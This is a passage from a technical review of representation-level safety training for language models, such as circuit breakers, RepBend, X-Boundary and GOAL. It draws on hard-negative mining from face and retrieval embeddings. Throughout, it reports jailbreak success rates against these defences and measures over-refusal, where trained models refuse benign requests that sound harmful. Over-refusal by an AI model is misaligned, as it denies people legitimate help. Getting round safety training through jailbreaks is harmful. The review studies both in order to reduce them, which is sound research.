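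Wrong labels therefore meet the mechanism condition for recurring in safety training. The retraining experiments by Zou and colleagues and by Simko and colleagues changed the loss or the kinds of data, not the share of wrong labels, so they don't show whether wrong labels cause damage. The experiment on faces would be easy to adapt by moving a known share of benign texts into the harmful set, retraining the model, and measuring over-refusal on texts of the same kind.

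### Harmless tokens in harmful answers

A label that is right for a whole conversation can be wrong for most of its tokens. Instructions for making a poison contain words such as "the" and "then", and may include harmless advice such as wearing gloves. RMU and circuit breakers nevertheless apply their losses to every token of a harmful text. Zou and colleagues include the user's words, which they say makes the defence more robust. Yousefpour and colleagues define RepBend over an unspecified set of token positions, and list the choices made in earlier work: the last tokens of the prompt, the first tokens of the response, or all tokens.

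Disrupting the hidden states of ordinary words is not always a mistake. In a left-to-right language model, the hidden state of "the" depends on everything before it. In the middle of a poison recipe, that state may well carry information about the poison, so disrupting it could help stop the answer.

At the beginning of a text, however, the labels can contradict each other. "How do I make a" could begin a question about a cake or a bomb. If the preceding text is the same, these five words have identical hidden states in both cases, because the model has not yet processed the word that differs. The rerouting loss and the retain loss then push the same states in opposite directions, and no model can minimize both. In circuit breakers, the retain loss should dominate for most of training, because it grows with distance from the original states, while the rerouting loss cannot exceed 1. The rerouting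 loss on such tokens then stays high without doing much harm.

The hidden states that Zou and colleagues plotted for a few harmful answers fit this account. In most examples, the states began to change sharply partway through the opening words the researchers supplied. In one example, on Mistral-7B, they changed only after the model started writing. So the training did not simply disrupt every token of a harmful conversation. But the plots cover very few texts and don't show what happens to harmless tokens in benign conversations.

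Token labels also matter for the probes that Zou and colleagues trained for comparison. They trained each probe on all the response tokens, and the system stopped an answer if the probe flagged even one token, so the probe can flag very few harmless tokens. If an answer has 300 tokens and the flags are independent, the limit is about one harmless token in 4,700. That would block 6.2% of harmless answers, the rate Zou and colleagues allowed on Llama-3-8B. The real limit is probably looser, because neighbouring tokens tend to trigger the probe together. Still, a probe that has learned to classify "the" as harmful needs a high threshold, which lets more harmful answers through.

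A direct test would be to train circuit breakers only on answer tokens, or only on tokens from the first harmful detail onwards, and compare their over-refusal and attack success rates with those of the original method.

### Refusals in circuit-breaker data

The same reading order helps explain why Zou and colleagues deleted the request from some harmful examples and added refusals to the benign set. When Llama-3-8B reads a harmful request, it normally prepares to refuse, so its hidden states on the request and the first words after it partly reflect good behavior. If a training example pairs that request with a harmful answer, the rerouting loss treats all of these states as harmful and pushes them away. Training could then damage the refusals that the developers want to keep.

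Without the request, the model has nothing to refuse, and its states are closer to its states after an attack has bypassed the refusal. Simko and colleagues have a similar worry about plain harmful requests, so one variant of their defence also trains on adversarially generated examples.

The refusals in the benign set also protect the same states, because the retain loss penalizes changes to the states of a harmful request and its refusal. The deletion and the added refusals work best together. If the same request appears with a refusal in the benign set and with a harmful answer in the harmful set, its tokens have identical states but opposite labels. Deleting the request from the harmful example removes this conflict. Zou and colleagues deleted only some of the requests, so some conflict may remain.

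Attacks succeeded less often on the model trained without these refusals, possibly because it breaks down as soon as it reads a harmful request. Breaking down would stop attacks, but it would also replace clear refusals with gibberish. The model's weaker general ability fits this explanation, although Zou and colleagues did not test the explanation. They used neither measure on Mistral-7B, because it has no trained refusals to protect.

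If RepBend applies its loss to the request tokens, the same contradiction arises whenever a request appears with both a refusal and a harmful answer. Restricting the loss to the response would avoid most of this problem, because the hidden states can differ as soon as the refusal and the harmful answer use different words.

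## Sensitivity to how hard examples are chosen

Searching for hard examples during training selects more mislabeled ones, but without this search, training wastes most of its computation on triplets that already satisfy the margin. The result can depend as much on how examples are chosen as on the loss.

### Why random negatives teach so little

Wu and colleagues explain the waste with geometry. If embeddings of length 1 are spread evenly over a sphere in $n$ dimensions, the distance $d$ between two random ones follows the distribution

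$$q(d) \;\propto\; d^{\,n-2}\left(1-\tfrac14 d^2\right)^{\frac{n-3}{2}} .$$

In 128 dimensions, almost all distances between random points are close to 1.41, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Fewer than one random pair in a thousand is closer than 1.2, so almost no random negatives would contribute to a pairwise contrastive loss with a margin of 1.2. In the earlier FaceNet example, a negative had to be within a squared distance of 0.7 to affect the loss, whereas a typical random negative is at a squared distance of 2. Trained networks don't spread their embeddings perfectly evenly, but Wu and colleagues found a similar bell-shaped curve for the distances between different products in a trained network.

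Triplets with zero loss also dilute the useful ones when the loss is averaged over the whole batch. A batch with four images each of 32 people contains 47,616 triplets. With a margin of 0.2, Hermans and colleagues got a mean average precision of 60.5% when they averaged the loss over all triplets, and 64.3% when they averaged only over those with a loss above zero. The gap was also about four points at margins of 0.1 and 0.5, but two points at a margin of 1.0, where fewer triplets have zero loss.

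### Why the hardest negatives are unreliable

The hardest negatives give noisy gradients and can cause collapse, as described earlier. They also include a disproportionate share of mislabelled and badly photographed faces, which is partly why Schroff and colleagues decided against searching their whole training set for them.

Suppose one photograph of Ana, in a dataset of a million images, is mislabeled as Ben. A search of the whole dataset for Ana's nearest negative will probably return that photograph every time. A batch with 124 random negatives has about a one in 8,000 chance of including it. Searching only within a batch therefore limits the damage from wrong labels, but it misses most of the true hard negatives.

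### Five selection rules

| Rule | Positive | Negative | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any | any | most triplets have zero loss |
| Semi-hard | any | nearest one that is farther away than the positive | suitable negatives run out |
| Batch-hard | farthest in the batch | nearest in the batch | depends on batch size |
| Distance-weighted | any | sampled evenly across distances | needs a cap on the weights |
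| Easy-positive | nearest in the batch | any, semi-hard or hard | leaves a class in several clusters |

Semi-hard selection picks examples from a narrow band of distances. As training improves the embeddings, fewer and fewer examples fall within it, and progress slows. Wu and colleagues think this is why FaceNet took so long to train. Its loss fell much more slowly after 500 hours, and Schroff and colleagues trained it for 1,000 to 2,000 hours in total.

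Batch-hard selection takes the hardest examples from a small random sample, so they are only moderately hard relative to the whole dataset. It also adds almost no training time. When Hermans and colleagues instead searched a large part of the dataset between rounds of training, training time rose from 7 hours to 20.

Wu and colleagues proposed distance-weighted selection, which picks each negative with probability proportional to $1/q(d)$, so that rare distances come up as often as common ones. Under the formula above, distances near 1 are about 90 million times rarer than distances near 1.41, so a single very close negative could receive an enormous weight. Wu and colleagues therefore cap the weights, which also keeps out the negatives with the noisiest gradients.

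They compared three of the rules on the product search task. The table gives the share of queries for which the nearest image showed the right product.

| Loss | Random | Semi-hard | Distance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise contrastive | 30.1% | 49.4% | 39.2% |
| Triplet, unsquared distance | not tested | 47.4% | 54.5% |
| Wu and colleagues' own loss | 37.5% | 61.0% | 61.7% |

Wu and colleagues' own loss resembles the pairwise contrastive loss, except that the boundary between similar and dissimilar pairs is learned during training. With this loss, replacing random negatives with semi-hard ones adds 23.5 points. Replacing semi-hard negatives with distance-weighted ones then adds less than one point, compared with seven for the triplet loss. A network therefore needs some informative negatives, but how carefully they must be chosen depends on the loss. The contrastive loss's low score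 with distance-weighted negatives does not fit this pattern, and Wu and colleagues say they never found good settings for that combination.

The advantage of distance-weighted over semi-hard selection also depended on batch size. With the triplet loss, it shrank from 8.6 points with 40 images per batch to 5.9 points with 120, probably because a larger batch contains more semi-hard negatives.

Easy-positive selection is a rule for choosing which members of a class to pull together, and it works with any rule for choosing negatives.

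### What one training step does to a hard triplet

*Hard negative examples are hard, but useful* derives the size of the two effects described earlier, the rescaling of embeddings and the joint movement of nearby images. The derivation starts from a triplet loss without a margin. Let $S_{ap}$ be the cosine between the anchor and the positive, and $S_{an}$ the cosine between the anchor and the negative. Then

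$$L = -\log\frac{e^{S_{ap}}}{e^{S_{ap}}+e^{S_{an}}} .$$

If training could move the embeddings directly, one step would change them to

$$p + \beta a, \qquad n - \beta a, \qquad a + \beta(p-n),$$

where $\beta$ is the learning rate times $e^{S_{an}}/(e^{S_{ap}}+e^{S_{an}})$. The network then rescales each vector to length 1. Suppose that $\beta$ is small, and that the positive and the negative lie in directions from the anchor that are at right angles to each other. The cosines then change by approximately

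$$\Delta S_{ap} = 2\beta\,(1-S_{ap}^2), \qquad \Delta S_{an} = -2\beta\,(1-S_{an}^2).$$

The second formula contains the rescaling problem, because the change approaches zero as $S_{an}$ approaches 1.

The formulas still assume that training moves each embedding separately. Xuan and colleagues call the joint movement of nearby images *entanglement* and model it by adding a share of one change to the other:

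$$\Delta S_{an}^{\text{total}} = \Delta S_{an} + k\,S_{ap}S_{an}\,\Delta S_{ap} .$$

The constant $k$ sets the strength of the effect. The table shows the result for $S_{ap}=0.5$, $\beta=0.01$ and $k=0.5$. In every row, the step alone raises the cosine between the anchor and the positive by 0.015.

| Cosine of anchor and negative | Change without entanglement | Change with entanglement |
|---|---|---|
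| 0.3 (easy) | −0.0182 | −0.0171 |
| 0.7 (hard) | −0.0102 | −0.0076 |
| 0.9 (hard) | −0.0038 | −0.0004 |
| 0.985 (very hard) | −0.0006 | +0.0031 |

In the last row, the step moves the negative closer to the anchor, although the loss is meant to separate them. The negative at 0.7 is also hard, but training still pushes it away. So the problem occurs only with the hardest triplets, and its extent depends on $k$, which Xuan and colleagues chose by hand. They checked the prediction by training on the hardest negatives, and both cosines of the triplets they plotted moved towards 1 within the first dozen steps.

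### Dropping the pull from hard triplets

Their remedy replaces the loss on hard triplets with a simple penalty on the similarity of anchor and negative:

$$L = \begin{cases} \lambda\,S_{an} & \text{if } S_{an} > S_{ap},\\[2pt] \text{the ordinary triplet loss} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They set $\lambda$ to 1. With the same step size but without the pull, the change for the hardest triplet in the table would be about −0.0006 instead of +0.0031. The rescaling problem remains, so such pairs still separate slowly.

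The following scores give the share of queries for which the nearest image was correct.

| Image collection | Semi-hard negatives | Hardest negatives, new loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels-50K (hotel rooms) | 18.8% | 29.2% |
| CAR (car models) | 67.9% | 73.4% |
| CUB (bird species) | 56.7% | 57.7% |
| SOP (online products) | 81.0% | 81.9% |
| In-shop (clothes) | 90.6% | 90.9% |

The gain is largest for hotels, where a large share of triplets stayed hard throughout training, and smallest for clothes, where few did. This fits the claim that semi-hard selection misses information in hard negatives. Xuan and colleagues suggest that some pairs happen to start training very close together, so semi-hard selection never picks them and the network never learns to separate them.

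However, the new loss both adds the hardest negatives and weakens the pull within each class. Weakening that pull had already improved search among unseen classes in Xuan and colleagues' earlier work on easy positives, so the gain on cars could come from either change. Combining the weaker pull with semi-hard negatives would separate the two effects, but the loss as defined drops the pull only on hard triplets, which semi-hard selection never includes.

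### Filtering hard negatives in retrieval

Text retrieval has faced the same dilemma. The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) traces progress on MS MARCO by MRR@10 (scaled to 100). The score rose from 26.1 with random negatives to 29.9 with negatives from a keyword search, then to 33.0 with ANCE, which uses passages that the model itself ranks highly and updates them during training.

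Harder negatives therefore helped even without a filter, whereas the top-ranked passages in RocketQA lowered the score until Qu and colleagues filtered them. The systems differ in more than their negatives, so the results don't strictly conflict. Filtering also helped ANCE, whose score on TREC-COVID, a search test about the pandemic, rose from 65.4 to 73.5 when researchers corrected for false negatives. On Natural Questions, the same kind of correction raised the score of a system with mined negatives from 81.9 to 84.1. Wischounig and colleagues also list a 12% gain on MS MARCO, but that figure compares two different systems, ANCE and RocketQA.

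*RzenEmbed* (2025) uses a simple filter that leaves a negative out of the loss if its similarity to the positive exceeds a fixed threshold. This removes passages that mean the same thing as the right answer, but it can also remove a passage that differs from the answer in one decisive detail. Having a language model judge each candidate works better than a score threshold, according to the review of earlier work in *WebFAQ 2.0* (2026), but it requires much more computation.

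### Hard examples in safety losses

RMU, circuit breakers, RepBend and the basic triplet defence don't search for hard examples. They apply their losses to whatever harmful and benign texts are in a batch. The two gradient problems that Xuan and colleagues describe mostly don't arise either. Hidden states aren't rescaled to a fixed length, so no rescaling cancels the gradient of a Euclidean distance, though the cosine in circuit breakers still has a weak gradient near the starting point. The second problem, entanglement, requires a negative that moves when the weights change. A harmful state's negative is fixed because it comes from the frozen reference model. Only the benign triplet has a moving negative, which is the harmful mean.

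Still, a model that already refuses plain harmful requests may learn little from them. For this reason, Zou and colleagues deleted some of the requests, as described earlier, and Simko and colleagues generate harder examples. They define a hard negative as a harmful hidden state that closely resembles a benign one.

Simko and colleagues produce adversarial hidden states by inserting a small trained module inside the model. The module alters the hidden states so that the model becomes more likely to give harmful answers, and the defence then trains on the altered states. They keep retraining the module as the defence improves, much as ANCE keeps updating its negatives. They use a mix of 70% ordinary harmful states and 30% adversarial ones, and report no other ratio.

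The main danger of searching for hard examples is selecting mislabelled ones, since a photograph may look like a hard negative because its label is wrong. Generating examples avoids this because the adversarial states come from texts that the dataset already labels as harmful. However, the module can create hidden states that no real prompt would produce, and training on those might waste training time without making the model safer against attacks that change the wording of a request.

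### Results with and without adversarial states

The table compares the two versions of the triplet defence on Llama-3-8B. For the attack on input vectors, the best of six attempts counts.

| Attack and judge | Ordinary harmful states only | With adversarial states |
|---|---|---|
| Input vectors, StrongREJECT | 5 of 41 (12.2%) | 2 of 41 (4.9%) |
| Input vectors, HarmBench | 27 of 41 (65.9%) | 31 of 41 (75.6%) |
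| REINFORCE-GCG, StrongREJECT | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| REINFORCE-GCG, HarmBench | 0 of 80 | 3 of 80 |
| GCG, either judge | none | none |

Simko and colleagues conclude that the version with adversarial states performs best, based on one row of the table, where it leads by three requests. However, the HarmBench judge counted four more successful attacks against that version, and REINFORCE-GCG succeeded only against it. Chance could easily produce any of these differences.

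The StrongREJECT judge is probably more reliable here, because it makes fewer mistakes on garbled answers. It also gives a harmfulness score from 0 to 100, which fell from 14.6 to 8.7 on the attack on input vectors but rose from 0.5 to 7.0 on REINFORCE-GCG. This would make sense if the adversarial states protect against attacks that act on vectors, as the module does, but not against attacks on wording.

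Averages over single attempts don't settle which version is more robust. With the HarmBench judge, 23.8% of attempts succeeded against the ordinary version and 24.4% against the adversarial one. With StrongREJECT, the averages were 2.4% and 0.5%. The StrongREJECT comparison makes the adversarial version look better than it should, because that version's averages appear to cover five attack settings instead of six. The rates for individual settings are whole percentages, so they could average 24.4% over five settings but not over six. The 0.5% corresponds to one success in five settings, but the best-of-six count includes two requests, so the sixth setting must have contributed at least one more.

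Simko and colleagues also test whether the defence still moves the hidden states of harmful texts after translation or random capitalization. For each text, they take the altered version whose hidden states moved the least and divide that movement by the original's. The average ratio rose from 0.66 to 0.70 in cosine distance and stayed at 0.80 in Euclidean distance.

With adversarial states, the model scored 74.9% on GSM8K and 63.4% on MMLU, both within a point of the version without them. These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning. They don't measure how often the model refuses benign requests, which is the problem that training on benign-looking harmful examples would most likely cause. Training took up to 12 hours on one H200 GPU.

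### Fine-tuning on a model's own failures

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) did measure those refusals in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They took 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a synthetic collection of jailbreaks, and had Llama-3-8B answer each one 64 times. Three judge models voted on every answer. A prompt's hardness is the share of its answers that the majority labeled harmful.

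Gupta and colleagues dropped the 2,607 prompts on which the model never failed and the 5 on which it always failed. They paired each of the remaining 2,388 prompts with one of the model's own safe answers, then trained one copy of the model on the hardest half and another on a random half. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B.

The method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. Its loss is computed on the model's output and uses no distances, triplets or frozen reference model. The experiment therefore shows how selecting hard examples affects a safety-trained model, but not whether a loss on hidden states would respond the same way.

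A second version of the training alternated the harmful prompts with an equal number of benign prompts that look like jailbreaks, paired with helpful answers. The table gives its results.

| | 8B, hardest half | 8B, random half | 3B, hardest half | 3B, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 5.1% | 7.9% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| Attack success, WildGuardMix | 2.9% | 4.4% | 1.8% | 3.8% |
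| Refusal of jailbreak-like benign prompts, WildJailbreak | 49.0% | 30.0% | 66.2% | 52.4% |
| Refusal of jailbreak-like benign prompts, WildGuardMix | 51.2% | 39.8% | 72.5% | 54.5% |
| Refusal of plain benign prompts | 14.3% | 16.7% | 19.0% | 13.7% |

Before training, WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded against the 8B model 11.5% of the time, and the model refused 22.4% of WildJailbreak's jailbreak-like benign prompts. Choosing the hardest prompts made both models safer than choosing at random, but also made them refuse many more jailbreak-like benign prompts. The effect on plain benign prompts differed between the models.

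The increase in refusals is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test prompts. The WildJailbreak percentages are consistent with a set of 210 benign prompts, of which the 8B model refused 103 after training on the hardest half and 63 after training on the random half. The increase also appears in both models and on both collections. However, Gupta and colleagues list only one random seed, so the variation in refusal rate between training runs is unknown.

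They suggest that the hardest prompts push a model towards refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, while a broader selection teaches it finer distinctions. Their comparison can't fully test this, because the model sees the hard half in order from hardest to easiest and the random half in random order. The two sets also overlap, since a random half should contain about half of the prompts in the hard half. Separate sets might have produced an even larger difference in results.

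Unlike in face recognition, the easier examples here are more likely to be mislabeled than the hardest ones. In the easier half of the prompts for the 8B model, 39% produced a harmful answer only once in 64 attempts, and a single mistaken verdict could put a safe prompt among them. If the judges wrongly flag one safe answer in 1,000, about 6% of the prompts that the model always handles safely would enter the pool. Labels for the hardest prompts are more reliable because each rests on many harmful verdicts. Random selection includes more of the doubtful prompts, but they do little harm because the model still learns to answer them safely.

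Choosing harder prompts makes the model safer but increases refusals, and so does leaving out the benign prompts. When Gupta and colleagues trained the 8B model on the random half without the benign prompts, attack success on WildJailbreak was 3.1% and refusal of the jailbreak-like benign prompts was 78.6%. Linear interpolation between this model and the one with mixed training gives a refusal rate of about 58% at an attack success rate of 5.1%. The model trained on the hardest half had the same attack success rate with a refusal rate of 49.0%. The same calculation on the other collection and on the 3B model also favours the hardest half, by 4 to 9 points. The true trade-off may curve below the interpolated line, which would reduce or eliminate this advantage.

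## Benign requests that resemble harmful ones

A question about how methamphetamine harms the body is benign, but it shares a topic and the word "methamphetamine" with a request for instructions to make the drug. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu et al., 2025) uses this question as an example of a boundary-safe request. The question mentions something sensitive but has a safe and helpful answer, and its hidden states lie close to those of harmful text.

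Benign requests that resemble harmful ones are like photographs of two different people who look alike in face verification. The photographs are labelled correctly, unlike the mislabelled ones described earlier, but their embeddings start out close together. Random training data contains few such cases. Suppose that one everyday conversation in 10,000 asks about the harm that drugs do. Circuit-breaker training runs for 150 steps with 16 texts per batch, so if all its benign texts were random conversations, only about 21% of training runs would include such a question. Zou and colleagues partly make up for this by adding XSTest, but it has only 250 safe prompts.

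### How a push spreads to texts outside the training data

In a hypothetical model with two features, one for drugs and one for instructions, a request for a drug recipe is (1, 1), a request for a cake recipe is (0, 1), and a question about the drug's harm is (1, 0). Training has to move the drug request by 1 and leave the cake request where it is. If the movement is a weighted sum of the two features, the only solution is a weight of 1 on drugs and 0 on instructions. The question about harm then also moves by 1, although it never appeared in training.

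Adding the health question to the benign data rules out this solution, and no other weights work. The model then needs a feature that is active only when drugs and instructions occur together. Real models have thousands of dimensions and probably represent such combinations, but training doesn't require the model to use them until the data includes a text for which the simpler rule fails.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) makes a similar argument about gradients. If two prompts have similar gradients, a training step that teaches the model to refuse one also makes it more likely to refuse the other. The paper proposes contrastive training before safety training to make benign prompts that sound toxic less similar to toxic ones.

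Models seem to refuse benign requests more often when the requests' hidden states lie near those of harmful ones. *OR-Bench* (2024) is a large collection of benign prompts that sound harmful. For example, Llama-3-70B refused a question about legitimate ways to keep one's assets from being discovered. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) plotted the hidden states of these prompts in two models. The main set of 80,000, which models rarely refuse, lay near ordinary benign requests, while a hard subset of about 1,000 lay nearer to harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* rewrote benign prompts in stages to make them less like the harmful training requests, and refusals fell as the prompts became less similar. The rewriting changed both the wording and the hidden states, so the experiment can't show which change reduced refusals.

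The overlap also depends on the layer. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chen and colleagues could distinguish harmful from boundary-safe requests at layer 13, but the two groups overlapped more and more in later layers. Their plots show only two dimensions, which may exaggerate the overlap. If the pattern holds in other models, it would be harder to move harmful text without also moving nearby safe text using a loss at layer 20, such as the one in circuit breakers, than using a loss at layer 13.

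### The three losses of X-Boundary

X-Boundary adds one term to the circuit-breaker loss. Let the subscript $R$ stand for a refusal of a harmful request, and $S$ for a boundary-safe request with a helpful answer. As before, $h'$ comes from the model in training and $h$ from the frozen reference model. The losses are

$$L_{\text{erase}} = \max\bigl(0,\cos(h'_H, h_H)\bigr), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \|h'_B - h_B\|,$$

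$$L_{\text{separate}} = \max\bigl(0,\cos(h'_R, h_S)\bigr).$$

The erase loss is the same as the rerouting loss. The retain loss is also unchanged, but its benign data now includes boundary-safe requests with helpful answers, alongside everyday conversations and refusals. On Llama-3-8B, the shared weight of the erase and separation losses falls from 10 to 4 over 180 steps, while the retain weight rises from 0 to 6.

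The separation loss can directly move only the refusal state, because the boundary-safe state in the formula is fixed. The model confuses harmful answers with boundary-safe requests, but the loss affects their states only through the weights they share with the refusals.

Lu and colleagues chose refusals because they expect training to turn most harmful states into refusal states. Separating refusals from boundary-safe text would then separate harmful answers from it too. But the erase loss doesn't specify what harmful states should become, so the harmful answers may not end up as refusals.

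The retain loss also opposes the separation loss, because it penalizes moving the same refusal states. For example, a refusal state of length 10 at 60 degrees to a boundary-safe state has to move by at least 5 to reach a right angle. The shortest such move lowers its separation loss from 0.5 to 0 but raises its retain loss from 0 to 5. The separation loss should therefore have most of its influence early in training, when the retain weight is close to zero.

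After training with the separation term, the angle between helpful answers and refusals was larger, and boundary-safe states had turned less from their original directions. The only refusals measured were of boundary-safe requests, so the measurement doesn't show where harmful answers went. The result suggests a simpler explanation for the method's effect, that the model becomes less likely to slip into refusing boundary-safe requests.

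### Results on four over-refusal tests

Lu and colleagues took up to 500 boundary-safe prompts from OR-Bench, removed overlap with its test set, and had GPT-4o write the answers. They also trained their own circuit-breaker models for comparison, adding harmful multi-turn conversations. The table shows results on Llama-3-8B as parts of the method are added one at a time. The ActorAttack column covers a multi-turn attack, and the other columns give the share of benign requests the model refused.

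| Llama-3-8B | ActorAttack success | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.5% | 6.8% | 9.0% | 8.0% | 13.7% |
| Circuit breakers, single-turn data only | 36.5% | 12.0% | 16.0% | 14.3% | 26.0% |
| Circuit breakers, with multi-turn data | 16.5% | 23.6% | 27.7% | 36.0% | 52.0% |
| Also with boundary-safe data | 15.0% | 14.0% | 18.0% | 11.7% | 35.3% |
| Also with the separation loss (X-Boundary) | 16.5% | 8.4% | 14.0% | 8.0% | 28.7% |

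Circuit breakers trained with multi-turn data raised the refusal rate on OR-Bench from 8% to 36%. With X-Boundary, the rate was 8%, and ActorAttack succeeded as often as it did with circuit breakers. X-Boundary did less well on PHTest, a set of safe prompts that look suspicious, where it refused twice as many requests as the original model.

On Mistral-7B, circuit breakers raised refusals from 4.3% to 55.0% on OR-Bench and from 13.0% to 50.0% on PHTest. X-Boundary raised them to 10.3% and 26.3%. ActorAttack succeeded 70% of the time against the original model, 15% against circuit breakers, and 16% against X-Boundary.

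Over-refusal of this kind doesn't require a loss on hidden states. Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to answer harmful conversations with refusals, and the resulting model refused 57.3% of PHTest requests, slightly more than the model trained with circuit breakers.

Most of X-Boundary's improvement came from the boundary-safe data. Averaged over the four tests, adding this data lowered refusals by 15 points on Llama-3-8B, 17 on Mistral-7B and 12 on Qwen2.5-7B. The separation loss then lowered them by another 5, 8 and 8 points. The data helped most on OR-Bench, whose test prompts come from the same source as this data. On OKTest, which uses handwritten prompts, the data alone increased refusals on Qwen2.5-7B from 26.0% to 28.3%, and the separation loss then lowered them to 16.7%.

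These experiments link the mechanism to the symptom, and such evidence is missing for most of the earlier failures. Adding boundary-safe text to the benign data, with the loss unchanged, made the model refuse less. Adding the separation loss reduced refusals further in all twelve combinations of model and test. ActorAttack succeeded 1.5 to 2.5 points more often with the separation loss, so a weaker defence might explain a little of the drop in refusals. Each version was trained only once.

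Adding more boundary-safe data can make a model more vulnerable to attack. On Mistral-7B, it raised the success rate of another multi-turn attack, RedQueen, from 11.5% to 30.0%, and the separation loss brought it back down to 13.5%. Lu and colleagues also report that training with 500 boundary-safe examples and no separation loss hardly lowered the attack success rate. They must have seen this on a model other than Llama-3-8B, where they used 500 examples and attack success still fell to 15%. They settled on 200 examples for Mistral-7B and 100 for Qwen2.5-7B.

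With X-Boundary, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered 13.3% of harmful HarmBench requests, down from 55.4%, but its refusals of benign requests rose from 1.0% to 7.3% on OR-Bench and from 4.7% to 12.0% on PHTest. Circuit breakers barely changed either kind of error. The over-refusal rates for X-Boundary may be wrong, because the paper reports the same four rates for a second reasoning model, which looks like a copying mistake.

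### A much smaller increase on everyday requests

The refusal rate rose by 28 points on OR-Bench, much more than the rise from 2.2% to 6.2% that Zou and colleagues found on WildChat. This is mainly because WildChat consists of everyday requests, while every OR-Bench prompt sounds harmful. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model from 2024, refused 20.6% of the same WildChat requests.

The models differ too. Lu and colleagues trained one version on single-turn data only, which makes it the closest match to the original circuit breakers. Its refusals rose by 6 points on OR-Bench and 12 on PHTest. Training on multi-turn conversations accounts for the rest of the increase. An attacker often begins these conversations with innocent questions about a sensitive topic, so the loss pushes away hidden states that closely resemble those of boundary-safe requests. Lu and colleagues also applied the loss at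 more layers than Zou and colleagues did, and trained for 30 more steps.

Both results can be accurate, but they matter to different people. Someone who asks for recipes and travel advice would rarely notice the change, but a nurse who asks about overdoses all day could find that a third of the questions fail.

### One loss with two sets of training data

Yousefpour and colleagues tested models on benign prompts that look like jailbreaks, the kind that models refused more often after training on the hardest harmful prompts. The table gives the share of these prompts that each model answered. The two circuit-breaker models use the same loss, but Yousefpour and colleagues trained one of them on their own data, which they also used for RepBend, RMU and NPO.

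| Jailbreak-like benign prompts answered | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Circuit breakers, published model | 52.4% | 82.0% |
| Circuit breakers, retrained | 89.2% | 97.6% |
| RepBend | 89.2% | 93.6% |
| RMU | 72.4% | 90.4% |
| NPO | 43.2% | 70.0% |

On Llama-3-8B, the published circuit-breaker model answered 52.4% of the prompts and the retrained one answered 89.2%. The paper gives the test size as 210 prompts, but the percentages fit 250, which would mean 131 answers against 223. The gap is far too large to be due to chance with either test size.

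The training data is the most likely cause. Unlike the published model, the retrained one learned partly from WildGuardMix, which contains harmless and harmful requests, some plain and some written to look adversarial. The retrained model also had a larger $\alpha$ (15 instead of 10) and trained for 200 steps instead of 150, but both changes should move hidden states farther, so neither would explain the result.

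A weaker defence can't explain the gap on Llama-3-8B either, because attacks succeeded about equally often against both models. It may explain part of the gap on Mistral-7B, where the retrained model was clearly easier to attack.

XSTest would not have revealed the problem, since the published Llama-3-8B model scored 85.8% on it and the retrained one 84.4%. The published model had trained on XSTest, so its good score is weak evidence of how it handles other benign requests that resemble harmful ones. The jailbreak-like prompts have the opposite bias, because they come from WildJailbreak, which also supplied harmful requests for the retrained model, so that model had already seen their style.

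When the data stays the same, the loss still affects how many prompts the model answers. Llama-3-8B answered 89.2% of the prompts with either RepBend or the retrained circuit breakers, 72.4% with RMU and 43.2% with NPO. RepBend reaches its rate without a term that pushes harmful and benign text apart, so such a term is not necessary if the benign data covers the right kind of request. The separation loss in X-Boundary seems to help most when the benign data differs in style from the requests the model later receives.

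### Gradient projection with a contrastive loss

Chen and colleagues' method, GOAL, fine-tunes a model on answers. To reduce over-refusal, it also uses the contrastive loss with the memory bank described earlier and changes the gradients of boundary-safe examples.

They first compute the gradient of every harmful training example, whose target answer is a refusal. These gradients resemble one another, so a few directions capture most of them. Chen and colleagues keep the ten most important ones and store them as the columns of a matrix $V$. For a boundary-safe example with gradient $g$, training then uses

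$$\tilde g = g - VV^{\top} g,$$

which removes the part of the gradient that lies along the refusal directions. The gradients of harmful and everyday examples stay as they are.

Suppose the only refusal direction is (1, 0) and a boundary-safe example has the gradient (0.3, 0.4). The projection turns this gradient into (0, 0.4). A small step using the original gradient would lower the example's loss by 0.25 times the learning rate, while the projected gradient lowers it by 0.16 times the learning rate. The model still learns to answer the request, but more slowly and without moving along the refusal direction.

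The projection leaves the harmful gradients unchanged, although Chen and colleagues conclude that these gradients spread refusals to boundary-safe requests. Giving harmful examples less weight would address the cause more directly, but as described earlier, it made the model much less safe. The projection could also remove a useful correction when a boundary-safe gradient points away from refusal.

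For the contrastive loss, let $s_p$ be the cosine between the last token's hidden state and a stored state of the same class, and $s_n$ its cosine with a stored state of the other class. Writing $[x]_+$ for $\max(0,x)$, the loss for one text is

$$L = \log\Bigl[1 + \sum_n e^{\gamma\,[s_n+m]_+\,(s_n-m)}\;\sum_p e^{-\gamma\,[1+m-s_p]_+\,(s_p-1+m)}\Bigr].$$

With the margin $m$ at 0.25, training aims for cosines above 0.75 within a class and below 0.25 between classes. The factor $\gamma$, set to 80, makes the loss rise steeply when cosines miss these targets. With one stored state of each class, a same-class cosine of 0.8 and an other-class cosine of 0.6 give a loss of 22, which drops to 0.03 if the other-class cosine falls to 0.2. Unlike the separation loss in X-Boundary, this loss moves harmful and boundary-safe requests directly.

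The table shows the share of benign requests answered after training on the 500 examples described earlier, averaged over five tests: XSTest, the hard part of OR-Bench, PHTest, OKTest and CoCoNot. The last two contributed no training examples.

| Boundary-safe requests answered | Gemma-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.7% | 61.9% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples | 76.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
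| With the contrastive loss | 80.6% | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| With the projection | 82.8% | 87.4% | 86.8% |
| With both (GOAL) | 85.7% | 90.9% | 89.7% |

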